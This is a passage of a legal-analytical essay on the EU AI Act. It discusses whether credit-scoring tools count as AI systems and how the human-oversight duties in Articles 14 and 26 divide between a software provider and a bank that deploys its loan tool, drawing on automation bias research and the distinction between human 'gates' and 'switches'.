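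The table of points is an awkward case for the proposal, because the COMPAS scale in the Stanford factsheet seems to belong in the same row. Its developers have the weights, so they can work out any defendant's score and change the formula if they dislike the result. A test based on developers' control might therefore exclude the kind of simple but dangerous tool that motivated the proposal. A test based on the judge's control, which is clearly limited, would cover most commercial software as well, since people who buy tax or payroll software can't change its formulas either.

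The criticism of "infer" is therefore stronger than the case for replacing it with limited controllability. Meinel and colleagues call limited controllability an indicator, and it may work better as evidence in hard cases than as the whole test. For instance, a regulator who is unsure whether a piece of software counts as AI could reasonably ask whether its makers can explain and predict what it does.

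### Two scorecards from the same data

Human control can already affect whether a system is AI, but at an earlier stage than the bank has in mind. Poretschkin and Naeven show this with an experiment on credit scorecards, which are tables used to score applicants by adding up points for their answers. They built two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A computer made most of the design choices for one, and people made them for the other.

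They compare the two on a scale of how much the data, rather than the developers, determine how a system turns inputs into outputs.

| Level | What the data determine | Example | Can it infer, in the Act's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Logistic regression | Unclear |
| 2 | Which of several predefined options to use | Automatic choice of variables | Unclear |
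| 3 | The structure of the rules | Decision trees | Yes |
| 4 | Also the features that the rules use | Neural networks | Yes |

Level 3 is divided into level 3a, where the system constructs rules that a person can read, and level 3b, where its logic stays implicit in the data. The scale does not cover systems that reason from encoded knowledge.

Both scorecards began with binning, which means dividing a variable such as monthly income into bands so that everyone in a band gets the same points. For the automated scorecard, a decision tree set the boundaries by finding the split that best separated borrowers who defaulted from those who did not, then splitting the resulting groups again. A good split reduces the groups' average entropy. Entropy measures how mixed a group is and is given by H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each outcome in the group.

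For example, suppose 20 out of 100 borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.72 using base-2 logarithms. If an income boundary divides them into two groups of 50, with 18 defaults in one and 2 in the other, the average entropy falls to 0.59. A boundary that left 10 defaults in each group of 50 would not reduce the entropy, so the algorithm would prefer the first boundary.

For the manual scorecard, Poretschkin and Naeven looked at tables of default rates and adjusted the bands by hand until they were informative and easy to explain. They chose five income bands, divided at 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000. The decision tree produced eight, with boundaries such as 3,332.5 and 4,621.5. In both cases people set limits in advance, such as requiring each band to contain at least 5% of borrowers.

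An algorithm chose the variables for the automated scorecard one at a time, always adding the one that most improved its predictions, until the improvement became too small. For the manual scorecard, the researchers dropped variables they could not divide into sensible bands and kept the rest if they passed a standard threshold for predictive value. Logistic regression then set the points for both scorecards, with every 20 extra points doubling the odds that a borrower will not default.

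The automated scorecard reached level 3a because of its decision trees, while the manual one reached only level 1. But they performed almost equally well on the 30% of borrowers whom the researchers had held back for testing. The automated scorecard had an AUROC of 0.8517 and the manual one 0.8502. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The automated scorecard therefore ranked about 15 more pairs correctly in every 10,000. The gap in average precision, which is more informative when defaults are rare, was slightly larger, at 0.3737 against 0.3602.

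Some parts of the scorecards are nearly identical. For payments that were 30 to 59 days late, both methods produced the same three bands: none, one, and two or more. The automated scorecard gives these bands 8, −13 and −28 points, and the manual one gives them 8, −14 and −29. In both, one late payment roughly halves an applicant's estimated odds of not defaulting. An applicant couldn't tell from these points whether a person or an algorithm had chosen the bands.

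The two scorecards may still differ in legal status. If paragraph 42 excludes ordinary regression, the manual scorecard may not be AI, while the automated one still is. If fitting weights to data is enough for inference, both are AI. Poretschkin and Naeven leave this open. Recital 12 seems to support the second reading better, since it refers to deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and a regression derives its weights from data.

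In paragraph 49, the European Commission also excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Its examples are very crude, such as always predicting the average price of a stock. Both scorecards do far better than one that gave everyone the average risk, which would have an AUROC of 0.5. But if hand-built regression counts as a basic rule, a firm could argue that even the automated scorecard is excluded, because the manual one performs almost as well. The Commission probably did not intend this, since Annex III lists credit scoring, but it set no threshold for what counts as basic.

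### What developers can change

Not every human intervention during development lowers a system's level. In the automated scorecard, the second and third income bands both carry −3 points, so an analyst would probably merge them. Poretschkin and Naeven would still place the scorecard at level 3a, because the remaining structure comes from the data. But they say that an analyst who threw out the tree's boundaries and drew new ones would destroy the capability to infer.

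That is a little too strong, since the regression would still fit its weights to the data and remain at level 1. Poretschkin and Naeven give a whole system the level of its highest component, so to bring the scorecard down to level 1, the analyst would have to replace every band that a tree had drawn, not just the income bands, and the automatic choice of variables as well. The Act contains no such rule, but some rule like it is needed, because someone who examined only the final regression would miss the decision trees that determined what went into it.

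Control in use does not have the same effect. Villalobos-Quesada examines SPIDeRR, a logistic regression tool that estimates the probability of rheumatic diseases from a questionnaire. Researchers chose its variables, and training determined their weights. Its developers have not yet deployed it. When they do, it will produce a result only after a patient or doctor enters answers and asks for one. Villalobos-Quesada finds some autonomy and inference during development but very little of either in use, and concludes that the tool's status as an AI system is uncertain.

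In the Commission's view, a system need not show every element of the Act's definition of AI in both the building phase and the use phase. Villalobos-Quesada notes that this is hard to reconcile with giving more weight to use, which one could argue for because the Act regulates products that people put on the market or into service. The user's control over SPIDeRR therefore does little to keep it outside the Act. Whether fitting its weights was inference is a harder question.

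The useful evidence for the bank is therefore in the software firm's development records. If an algorithm drew the bands, the tool is very probably AI. If analysts drew them and chose the variables, its status depends on how courts treat regression. Whether a loan officer reviews the applications does not matter in either case.

The experiment also supports the worry about arbitrage. If hand-built scorecards are outside the Act, a firm could avoid the high-risk rules by paying analysts to draw the bands, with almost no loss of accuracy. A control test based on what developers can foresee and change would at least treat the two scorecards alike, because people can read and edit every band in both. But it might exclude both, along with much of the credit scoring that Annex III is supposed to cover.

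A simpler fix would be for the Court of Justice to hold that fitting weights to data counts as inference. Both scorecards would then be AI, as would a European version of COMPAS, and firms would gain nothing by drawing the bands by hand. Villalobos-Quesada warns that treating simple statistical systems as AI can create unnecessary burdens. That is a real drawback, although the heaviest duties would apply only to systems with high-risk uses. The hand-written benefits program would stay outside the Act, and covering it would probably require new legislation, because lawmakers deliberately excluded such programs in Recital 12.

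## What the duty requires, and from whom

Once the high-risk rules apply to the bank's loan tool, the AI Act will divide the duty of human oversight between the software firm and the bank. Under Article 14, the firm must build a tool that people can oversee. This property of the tool is close to what engineers call controllability. Under Article 26, the bank must organise the activity of overseeing it.

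The firm and the bank can't easily do each other's part. The firm can't decide how many files an officer gets in a day, and the bank can't add a "reject" button to software it doesn't control. But in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser who helps companies prepare for the Act describes a common belief among deployers that compliance is "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience, not a survey, but the mistake is easy to make because the Act's article entitled "Human oversight" puts its duties on providers.

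### What the software firm must build

Article 14(1) requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while it is in use. This is narrower than ISO/IEC's definition of controllability, which allows the controller to be another piece of software. A loan tool that only software could correct would fail Article 14. So would a tool that people could examine only in a yearly audit, because oversight has to be possible during use. But "can be" sets a standard for the tool rather than for the people overseeing it, so a provider is not in breach merely because an officer at one bank never reads the files.

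Under Article 14(2), oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A firm with poor training data therefore can't rely on loan officers to correct the results. The firm must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An officer who confirms every result without reading it is arguably misusing the tool, and this is easy to foresee, so a tool that works well only for diligent officers may not be enough.

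Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measures, which must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The firm can build measures into the tool, such as a screen that shows the reasons for a score. It can also specify measures for the bank to carry out, such as a limit on how many files one officer reviews in a day. The firm may use either kind or both, and it might be tempted to leave everything to the bank because a manual costs less than an interface. Article 14(4) prevents this by requiring the firm to supply the tool in a form that enables its overseers to do five things. One of these is to override the tool, which an officer can't do if the firm supplies a manual but builds no override.

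The table lists the five abilities. The examples for the loan tool are illustrations, since the Act does not go into this much detail.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the firm could supply | What the bank would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Accuracy figures, known weaknesses, a view of results across many files | Training, and someone who studies the overall results |
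| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings, and a screen that doesn't make "confirm" the easy choice | Workloads and targets that leave room to disagree |
| Interpret the output correctly | Reasons for each score in terms a loan officer understands | Officers who know enough about lending to judge the reasons |
| Decide not to use the tool, or override its output | A working "reject" button and a way to decide without a score | Permission to use them |
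| Intervene or stop the tool safely | A stop control that leaves unsent decisions unsent | A rule on who may stop it and who handles applications meanwhile |

The first and fourth abilities may require different people. An officer who sees one file at a time can overrule a bad score but may never notice a pattern. If an update made the tool refuse nearly everyone from one district, each refusal could look reasonable by itself. Someone has to compare results across files, and the bank could assign this to an analyst instead of a loan officer.

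The firm must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". For example, a stop button matters less in a tool that acts only when someone clicks than in one that sends out decisions overnight. Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification and normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

The firm also has to tell the bank how to oversee the tool. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists everything the instructions for use must contain. Point (d) of paragraph 3 covers the oversight measures. Other points also affect oversight, including those on the tool's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may create risks, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and how to collect and read its logs. For example, if the firm knows that its model is less reliable for young borrowers, an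 officer who learns this from the instructions can take more care with their files.

### What the bank must organise

Article 26(1) requires the bank to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it uses the tool according to these instructions. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't define these words. One of its recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, mentions an adequate level of AI literacy. According to another, deployers have duties because they know best how they will use the system and whom it will affect, so they may spot risks that its developers did not foresee.

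Of the four, authority may be the easiest for a bank to grant formally but withhold in practice. If an officer can confirm a score with one click but has to write a page of reasons and get a manager's signature to overrule it, few officers would overrule scores often, even though they are allowed to. Support presumably includes time. An officer who handles 400 files in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each, hardly enough to compare a score with three months of payslips.

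The bank must also monitor the tool according to the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the firm or its distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the bank found, for instance, that the tool refused women more often than men with the same finances, it would have to suspend use even if its officers had followed every instruction.

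If EU financial law regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank fulfils the AI Act's monitoring obligation by complying with those rules. This exception refers only to monitoring, so the bank must still assign competent overseers and follow the system's instructions for use. It is less clear whether the exception also covers the duties to inform and suspend, which are in the same subparagraph. It probably does not, because suspending a tool is a response to what monitoring has found.

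Article 26 also imposes duties that make oversight easier to check. The bank must ensure that the data it enters are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them. It must tell applicants that it uses the tool. It must also keep the tool's logs for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be short for loans, since many borrowers who default do so only after a year or more, and by then the bank would have deleted the record of who approved the loan. Banks under EU governance rules must instead keep the logs with the documents that financial law requires.

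### Must the bank carry out the firm's measures?

Suppose the firm's instructions specify that no officer should review more than 60 files a day and that a second officer should reassess one file in twenty without seeing the score. The bank assigns a well-trained officer who has full authority to overrule the tool, but it ignores both oversight measures. Is the bank in breach?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU AI Act requires providers to specify oversight measures, but that "deployers are not required to implement those measures in practice". They argue that deployers' general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and that their monitoring duty requires only passive observation and, if necessary, suspending use of the system. On their reading, the only explicit oversight obligation on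 deployers is to assign competent people to oversee the system. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, but its reading of Article 26 applies to every high-risk system.

Article 13(3)(d) is a problem for this view because it requires the instructions to include the oversight measures referred to in Article 14, some of which are for the deployer to carry out. If the bank must ensure that it uses the tool according to the instructions, it must carry out those measures. Gardhouse and colleagues cite Article 13(1), on transparency, for the duty to follow instructions, and do not address Article 13(3)(d) in their discussion of oversight.

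Article 26(3) supports the same conclusion. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The bank can choose which officers reassess the files, and when, but the stated purpose implies that it will implement the measures.

Gardhouse and colleagues could reply that paragraph 3 protects a freedom and does not impose a duty. In paragraph 2, legislators wrote that deployers "shall assign" oversight, and they could as easily have written that they "shall implement" the provider's measures. "Indicated" is also a weak word for something compulsory. Because a breach can lead to a large fine, a court might hesitate to piece together the obligation from several cross-references.

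That reply is unconvincing because the duty comes from Article 26(1), not from paragraph 3 alone. Article 26(1) uses "shall" and refers expressly to paragraph 3. The opposite reading would also weaken Article 14(3), which requires providers to ensure oversight through built-in measures, measures for the deployer, or both. If a provider relied on the deployer for an important safeguard, and the deployer were free to ignore it, nobody would be ensuring that safeguard.

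A further argument applies to lenders. Article 27 requires a deployer to assess a credit-scoring tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how the deployer implements oversight measures according to the instructions. The law firm Taylor Wessing includes this requirement in its summary of deployers' obligations. A bank that had ignored the measures would have no implementation to describe. The argument is weaker for the many deployers, such as most private employers, to whom Article 27 does not apply.

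Official readings also support a duty to implement, although none binds a court. In its summary of Article 14, the European Commission refers to "deployer-implemented controls". Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is more explicit. It writes in its guide to human oversight that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer "must implement them". The bank in the example therefore probably breaches Article 26(1), even though its officer meets every condition in Article 26(2).

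Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they describe the deployer's obligations as light. The bank's duty is only as demanding as the firm's instructions. If the firm writes only that "a qualified person should review the results", the bank has little to implement beyond what Article 26(2) already requires. The duty to monitor has the same weakness, because it also depends on the instructions. A firm that wants to sell to banks has a reason to keep those instructions undemanding.

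A firm could also protect itself with instructions that no bank could follow, such as telling officers to recalculate every score by hand. Article 14(3) gives the bank some protection by requiring the measures to be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". Even so, a private company writes part of its customer's legal obligations, and the customer may not have read them carefully before signing.

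### Who is in breach

The firm and the bank can each succeed or fail independently at their part of the duty, which gives four cases. The table assumes the firm is the provider and the bank is only a deployer.

| Can people oversee the tool? | Has the bank assigned a competent overseer? | Who is in breach? | What evidence would show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither | Tests of the interface, complete instructions, training records, logs in which officers sometimes disagree |
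| Yes | No | The bank | Missing training records, impossible workloads, rules that discourage overruling the score |
| No | Yes | The firm, and the bank too if it ignores signs of risk | The interface itself, gaps in the instructions, officers' complaints |
| No | No | Both | Evidence of both failures |

Even when the tool can be overseen and the officer is competent, the officer may confirm a refusal that turns out to be a mistake. The applicant might have a complaint under other laws, but one wrong decision does not show that the firm or the bank failed in its oversight duty. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to "prevent or minimise" risks, so some may remain. The bank would have to show both that its officer was competent and that it carried out the measures in the instructions.

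If the tool can be overseen but the bank assigns an untrained new employee to oversee it, the bank breaches Article 26(2). The firm's records would help prove this. If the instructions require officers to have a day's training on what the scores mean, and the bank has no record of any, the authority would hardly need an expert to establish the breach. The logs might provide further evidence. AESIA recommends that a system record both what it proposed and what the person finally decided, so that anyone can count how often the two differ. A low number would not prove a breach, because the scores may simply be good, but it would be a reason to examine the officer's workload and training.

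A careful bank should worry about the third case, in which the tool displays only "refuse", with no score or reasons, and the bank gives the file to its most experienced officer. The firm is in breach because the officer cannot interpret the output, while the bank starts out compliant. But the officer will soon notice that there is nothing to check and will probably tell a manager. From then on the bank may have reason to think that the tool puts applicants' rights at risk, and if it keeps using it anyway, it breaches Article 26(5).

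When both the bank and the firm fail, neither is excused by the other's failure, because their duties are separate and a breach of either does not depend on whether it caused harm. The bank could still argue that even a trained officer could have done nothing with such a tool, and the firm could argue that nobody at the bank would have used a better one. Those arguments could affect the size of the fine, since authorities have to consider the damage and each party's degree of responsibility.

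artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets out the penalties as amended in July 2026. Deployers who breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to a provider who breaches Article 14, although the list of penalties doesn't mention that article. It refers to Article 16, which obliges providers to ensure that their systems meet the high-risk requirements. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever of the two amounts is *lower*, and the amendment extended this to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

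This can make the maximum fines very unequal. The limit is €60 million for a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, but only €240,000 for a small software firm with a turnover of €8 million, even though the firm's tool, if nobody can oversee it, affects applicants at every bank that bought it. National authorities may impose much less than these limits. But a large bank has more to lose from poor oversight than its small supplier does, which may encourage it to inspect the tool before buying.

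### Automation bias and its causes

The psychology of oversight is messier than the table of breaches suggests. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that Article 14(4)(b) requires only the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, while many of its causes lie with the deployer. The provider controls the design of the interface and the content of the instructions, but the deployer has more influence over workload, training, working conditions and how accountable people are for their decisions. Tiredness and conscientiousness also matter, and vary from one officer to another.

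Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close the gap through Article 26(2). The article doesn't mention automation bias, but it requires "necessary" competence, training and support, and they argue that what is necessary depends on what Article 14 expects overseers to be able to do. A bank would then have to make its officers aware of the bias as far as the bank controls its causes. This reading is sensible, because it would be odd to call officers competent to oversee a tool if they didn't know about the one human weakness the Act names.

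But awareness may not achieve much. A firm could display a line of text reminding officers not to trust the score too much and consider its duty done. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this, and argue that the law should require measures that make automation bias less likely. A bank that halves an officer's workload may reduce the bias without making the officer more aware of it. Experiments would have to show whether such measures work.

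They also reject the view that a provider need only give overseers the opportunity to be aware of automation bias. They argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the provider must check whether its measures worked, and that actual automation bias could count as evidence that they did not. This seems right for the tests a provider can run before it sells the tool, but it is harder to accept once the tool is in use. The Act requires that overseers be "enabled" to remain aware, and if a bank gives an officer 400 files a day, the resulting bias is better evidence against the bank than against the provider.

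They are also concerned that the Act mentions only excessive trust, since an officer can also trust a tool too little and overrule accurate scores. A firm that wants to be sure it complies with Article 14(4)(b) may design its screens to encourage officers to disagree with the tool, because the article does not mention too much disagreement. The resulting errors would harm both the bank and the applicants whom the tool correctly rated as reliable but the officer refused.

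Proving the bias would be difficult in any case. One mistaken confirmation shows little, since careful officers make mistakes too, and psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias. Re-creating the bank's loan department in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely mainly on experts who review the conditions of oversight, such as what the bank told its officers and how quickly they decided. The 72 seconds per file would be useful evidence.

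It can also be unclear what an unbiased overseer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring, in which a provider treats its tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But the difference is only one candidate, and an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. The overseer is not bound by the provider's threshold and has to consider EU discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on fixed percentages. If the overseer accepts the result, it is hard to tell whether they showed automation bias or made a defensible judgment.

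### When the bank becomes the provider

All this assumes that the firm remains the provider. The bank can take over that role by putting its own name on the tool or substantially modifying it. If the bank only adds its name, a contract may leave the provider's obligations with the firm. The bank also becomes a provider if it takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the example of creating an agent to sift CVs. A bank that set up a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants would also become a provider, so it would have to make the chatbot overseeable and assign someone to oversee it.

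A bank might become a provider by removing oversight, if the removal counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Suppose the firm designed the tool to wait for a click, and the bank connects it to its mailing system so that refusals go out without anyone seeing them. The bank has arguably made such a change, and would then owe the duties in Article 14 as well as those in Article 26.

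According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Legislators also added breaches of this duty to the list of fines. But a provider doesn't have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. The maker of a chatbot can put this in its terms of use, and the bank would then have to make the chatbot overseeable without help from the company that understands it best.

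### What standards and official guidance add

Article 14 does not specify how many reasons a screen should show or how to test whether an officer understands them. Technical standards should supply this detail. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a European standard, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

No such standard for human oversight is ready. AESIA's guide refers to a draft, EN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, but the standards committee has since split up these subjects. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 1 as unpublished and covering only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards institute, released it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*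 (2026). DIN describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. These are mostly providers, so even the final standard may not settle much about a bank's duties as a deployer.

EN 18286, which covers quality management, is the first standard to obtain an Official Journal reference under the Act. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced this on 19 October 2026. *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, mentions human oversight among the subjects the standard addresses. But quality management concerns a provider's internal procedures, and a firm with excellent procedures could still sell a tool when no loan officer can follow the reasons for its outputs. ISO and IEC have a separate project for guidance on human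 oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, but international guidance does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the members of the European committee come largely from industry. This matters because the word "effectively" is open to interpretation, and the companies that help define effective oversight will later have to provide it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that these standards are developed more transparently.

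AESIA's guide is more useful to the bank than the draft standards are, because it assigns tasks to both parties. It proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the tool deliberately produces some wrong results to test whether people notice. The loan tool, for example, might recommend a loan whose monthly repayment exceeds the applicant's income. The provider builds this mode and makes it available only in test environments, since a deliberate error in real use could harm someone. The deployer uses it before launch and in training, and studies how its staff respond. AESIA also lists documents that each party should keep. For example, the provider describes how to interrupt the system, and the deployer explains whether its staff are in the loop or on it and what procedure they follow.

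In its guide, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, and advises against letting the system act first and having people correct it later. Article 14 of the Act contains no such general rule. The guide is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the July 2026 amendments.

The European Commission could resolve more of this. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidelines the Commission planned for 2026, including one set on the high-risk requirements and another on the obligations of providers and deployers. The Commission's draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and the guidelines on obligations do not seem to have appeared by early December. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission asks for comments on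 a questionnaire to help deployers with Article 27. That template may be the first official form on which a bank must record how it carries out the measures in the firm's instructions.

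## Is approving every output the same as overseeing the system?

Second, the bank claimed that it already meets its oversight duty because a loan officer confirms every result. This seems plausible because no applicant hears from the bank until a person has clicked to confirm, and checking every file sounds stricter than checking some. Spain's supervisory agency also prefers that a person validate each action of a high-risk system.

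Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approving and overseeing are different roles. They distinguish the two by asking what the process would do without the person, not by how close the person stands to the machine, which is how people often talk about being "in" or "on" the loop.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop to a gate, since the process yields no decision without that person. The loan officer is a gate because an application stays in the queue until someone confirms or rejects it.

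When a person is on the loop, the process runs without them, but they can prevent, change or override a decision, or alter the process itself. The veto window, with its one-day wait, puts the officer on the loop.

Requiring approval protects applicants when the officer is absent, but not when the officer is inattentive. If the tool handles 400 applications on a day when the officer is ill, no decisions go out under an approval requirement, while all 400 go out as the software decided them under a veto window. But if the officer is at work and not reading the files, all 400 can go out under either arrangement.

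Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scale of automation in 2000 that puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux think the scale hides a difference in kind, because the process can run without the person at level 6 but not at level 5.

Baum and Laux also consider a supervisor who watches carefully and never intervenes. If the process needs the supervisor's sign-off, the supervisor is a gate, however routine the sign-off is. If it doesn't, the supervisor has made no difference to any loan so far. They still count the supervision as valuable, since the supervisor would have stopped a bad decision if there had been one.

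The same person can be a gate for one process and a switch for another. In the paper's example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, so we have to say which process we mean before we can classify anyone.

### Three times to intervene

A switch can work at three different times. Baum and Laux call involvement synchronous when the person can intervene before a decision takes effect. The intervention doesn't have to be fast. The one-day veto window and a weekly review of decisions that the bank hasn't yet released are both synchronous.

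Asynchronous involvement comes after the decision. An auditor might read last month's refusals and find that the tool treats night-shift pay as irregular income. Correcting this helps the next nurse who applies, but not the one already refused, unless the bank reopens the case and decides again.

Anticipatory involvement means setting limits in advance. The bank could let the tool approve loans of up to €2,000 by itself, review the results every quarter and adjust the limit. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary design because it concerns a live process in a particular setting, and because people revisit the limit based on the results. It is especially useful for software that acts too quickly for anyone to watch. Like a later review, it affects how the process runs but can't protect an individual applicant from a mistake.

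### From a position to a job

Being a switch is still not enough for oversight. The third definition requires a human overseer to be systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Baum and Laux admit that it is hard to say how much reduction is "substantial", because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

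They conclude that oversight is always an on-the-loop role. If a process can't continue without a person's click, that person is part of the process and, in that role, is not overseeing it. That person may rubber-stamp every output. Rubber-stamping might satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but it would not make oversight effective.

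A bank officer who has 72 seconds for each of 400 files could instead spend 24 minutes on each of the 20 most doubtful ones, enough to read the payslips and telephone the applicant. This helps only if the bank has a good way to choose the 20. A tool that is confidently wrong about young borrowers won't mark their files as doubtful.

Switches also have problems. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. An officer who handles every file at least stays familiar with the work, while one who watches a dashboard has to stay alert with little to do.

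A means of oversight can also fall short when the feedback it collects is rarely used. In a field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. The tutors read anonymised chat logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week, which made them asynchronous overseers in Baum and Laux's terms. But the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, and used it only once to update the assistant.

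The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it mattered. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted that their interventions had any effect. Faas and colleagues attribute this to the missing connection between the tutors' feedback and the assistant's behaviour, which no change to the interface can supply. A study of eight tutors on one course can't establish how common the problem is, and a bad answer about statistics does less harm than a wrongly refused loan. Baum is also one of the researchers, so the study's use of the taxonomy is not independent support for it. But a bank could easily have the same problem if it recorded its loan officers' objections and nobody read them.

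### When the approver is also the overseer

Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but they think this creates a conflict that someone has to manage. The loan officer has a queue of decisions to approve and perhaps a daily target, but should be willing to hold up that queue when overseeing the tool. Every doubt the officer raises adds to their own work, and a serious fault in the tool would mean that they had been approving bad decisions for months.

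The officer's judgement may also no longer be independent. Baum and Laux call a person and a system "complementary" if the person could have reached the same judgement by other means, as when a judge weighs a risk score against the law and the facts of the case. They call the pair "hybrid" if the person's judgement depends on how the system represents the world. Their example is a surgeon who sees the edges of tissue through an augmented-reality display.

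A loan officer's judgment probably complements the model's at first, but after ten thousand scores the officer may have learned to see applicants as the model does. If the model marks down freelancers, the officer starts to see them as risky too. The officer then sincerely agrees with the score, but that agreement is hardly a second opinion. The same can happen with decisions to overrule a system. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger comes partly from years of working with an early-warning system. That influence remains even when the doctor overrules the system.

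Their first remedy is to divide oversight into layers. One person checks individual decisions as they happen, another looks for patterns across many decisions, and a third verifies that everyone is following the rules. If the loan officer has to both approve and oversee, the other two layers can provide some of the distance the officer lacks.

The second remedy is to design the tool to reveal disagreement between the officer and the model. For example, the officer could record a judgement of low, medium or high risk before seeing the model's score. If the two differed widely, the file would go to a colleague. This takes time, and it works badly if the officer has already absorbed the model's habits, because the two will then agree even when the model is wrong. Baum and Laux suggest comparing the approver's judgement with independent benchmarks. A bank's most obvious benchmark is whether borrowers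 repay, but it never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid. Baum and Laux accept that neither remedy removes the conflict.

### Two people and a face match

The AI Act seems to contradict the claim that a gate is not oversight. Article 14(5) concerns remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so each of them is a gate. This rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

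Yet the rule is in the article on human oversight. Recital 73, which explains the rule and is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the double check an "enhanced human oversight requirement". It also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two people who carry out the check.

The Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło reads the provision in the same way in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*. He treats a human in the loop as the most demanding of several models of oversight. He says Article 14(5) expressly requires this model, but the Act contains no general duty to use it. On his reading, an approval gate can be oversight, although most providers are free to choose another model.

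Article 14(5) is a fair test of Baum and Laux's taxonomy, even if they aren't interpreting the Act's terms, because they describe the oversight that the Act demands as an on-the-loop role. The double check is part of the required oversight rather than a separate safeguard. Although it applies "in addition" to other measures, the Act requires the oversight measures themselves to ensure it.

A better answer uses Baum and Laux's own point about choosing the process. The two verifiers are switches for the match, since the software finds it without them and they can then reject it, but they are gates for whatever the deployer does next. Article 14(5) also requires them to verify the match "separately", which calls for the independent judgement that Baum and Laux want from an overseer. Their theory can therefore accommodate Article 14(5).

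But the bank can give the same answer. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The tool produces its recommendation without the officer's approval, and the officer can press "reject". The officer is therefore a switch for the recommendation and a gate for the loan. The Act regulates the AI system, and the recommendation is that system's output, so the officer seems to be in the right position to oversee it after all.

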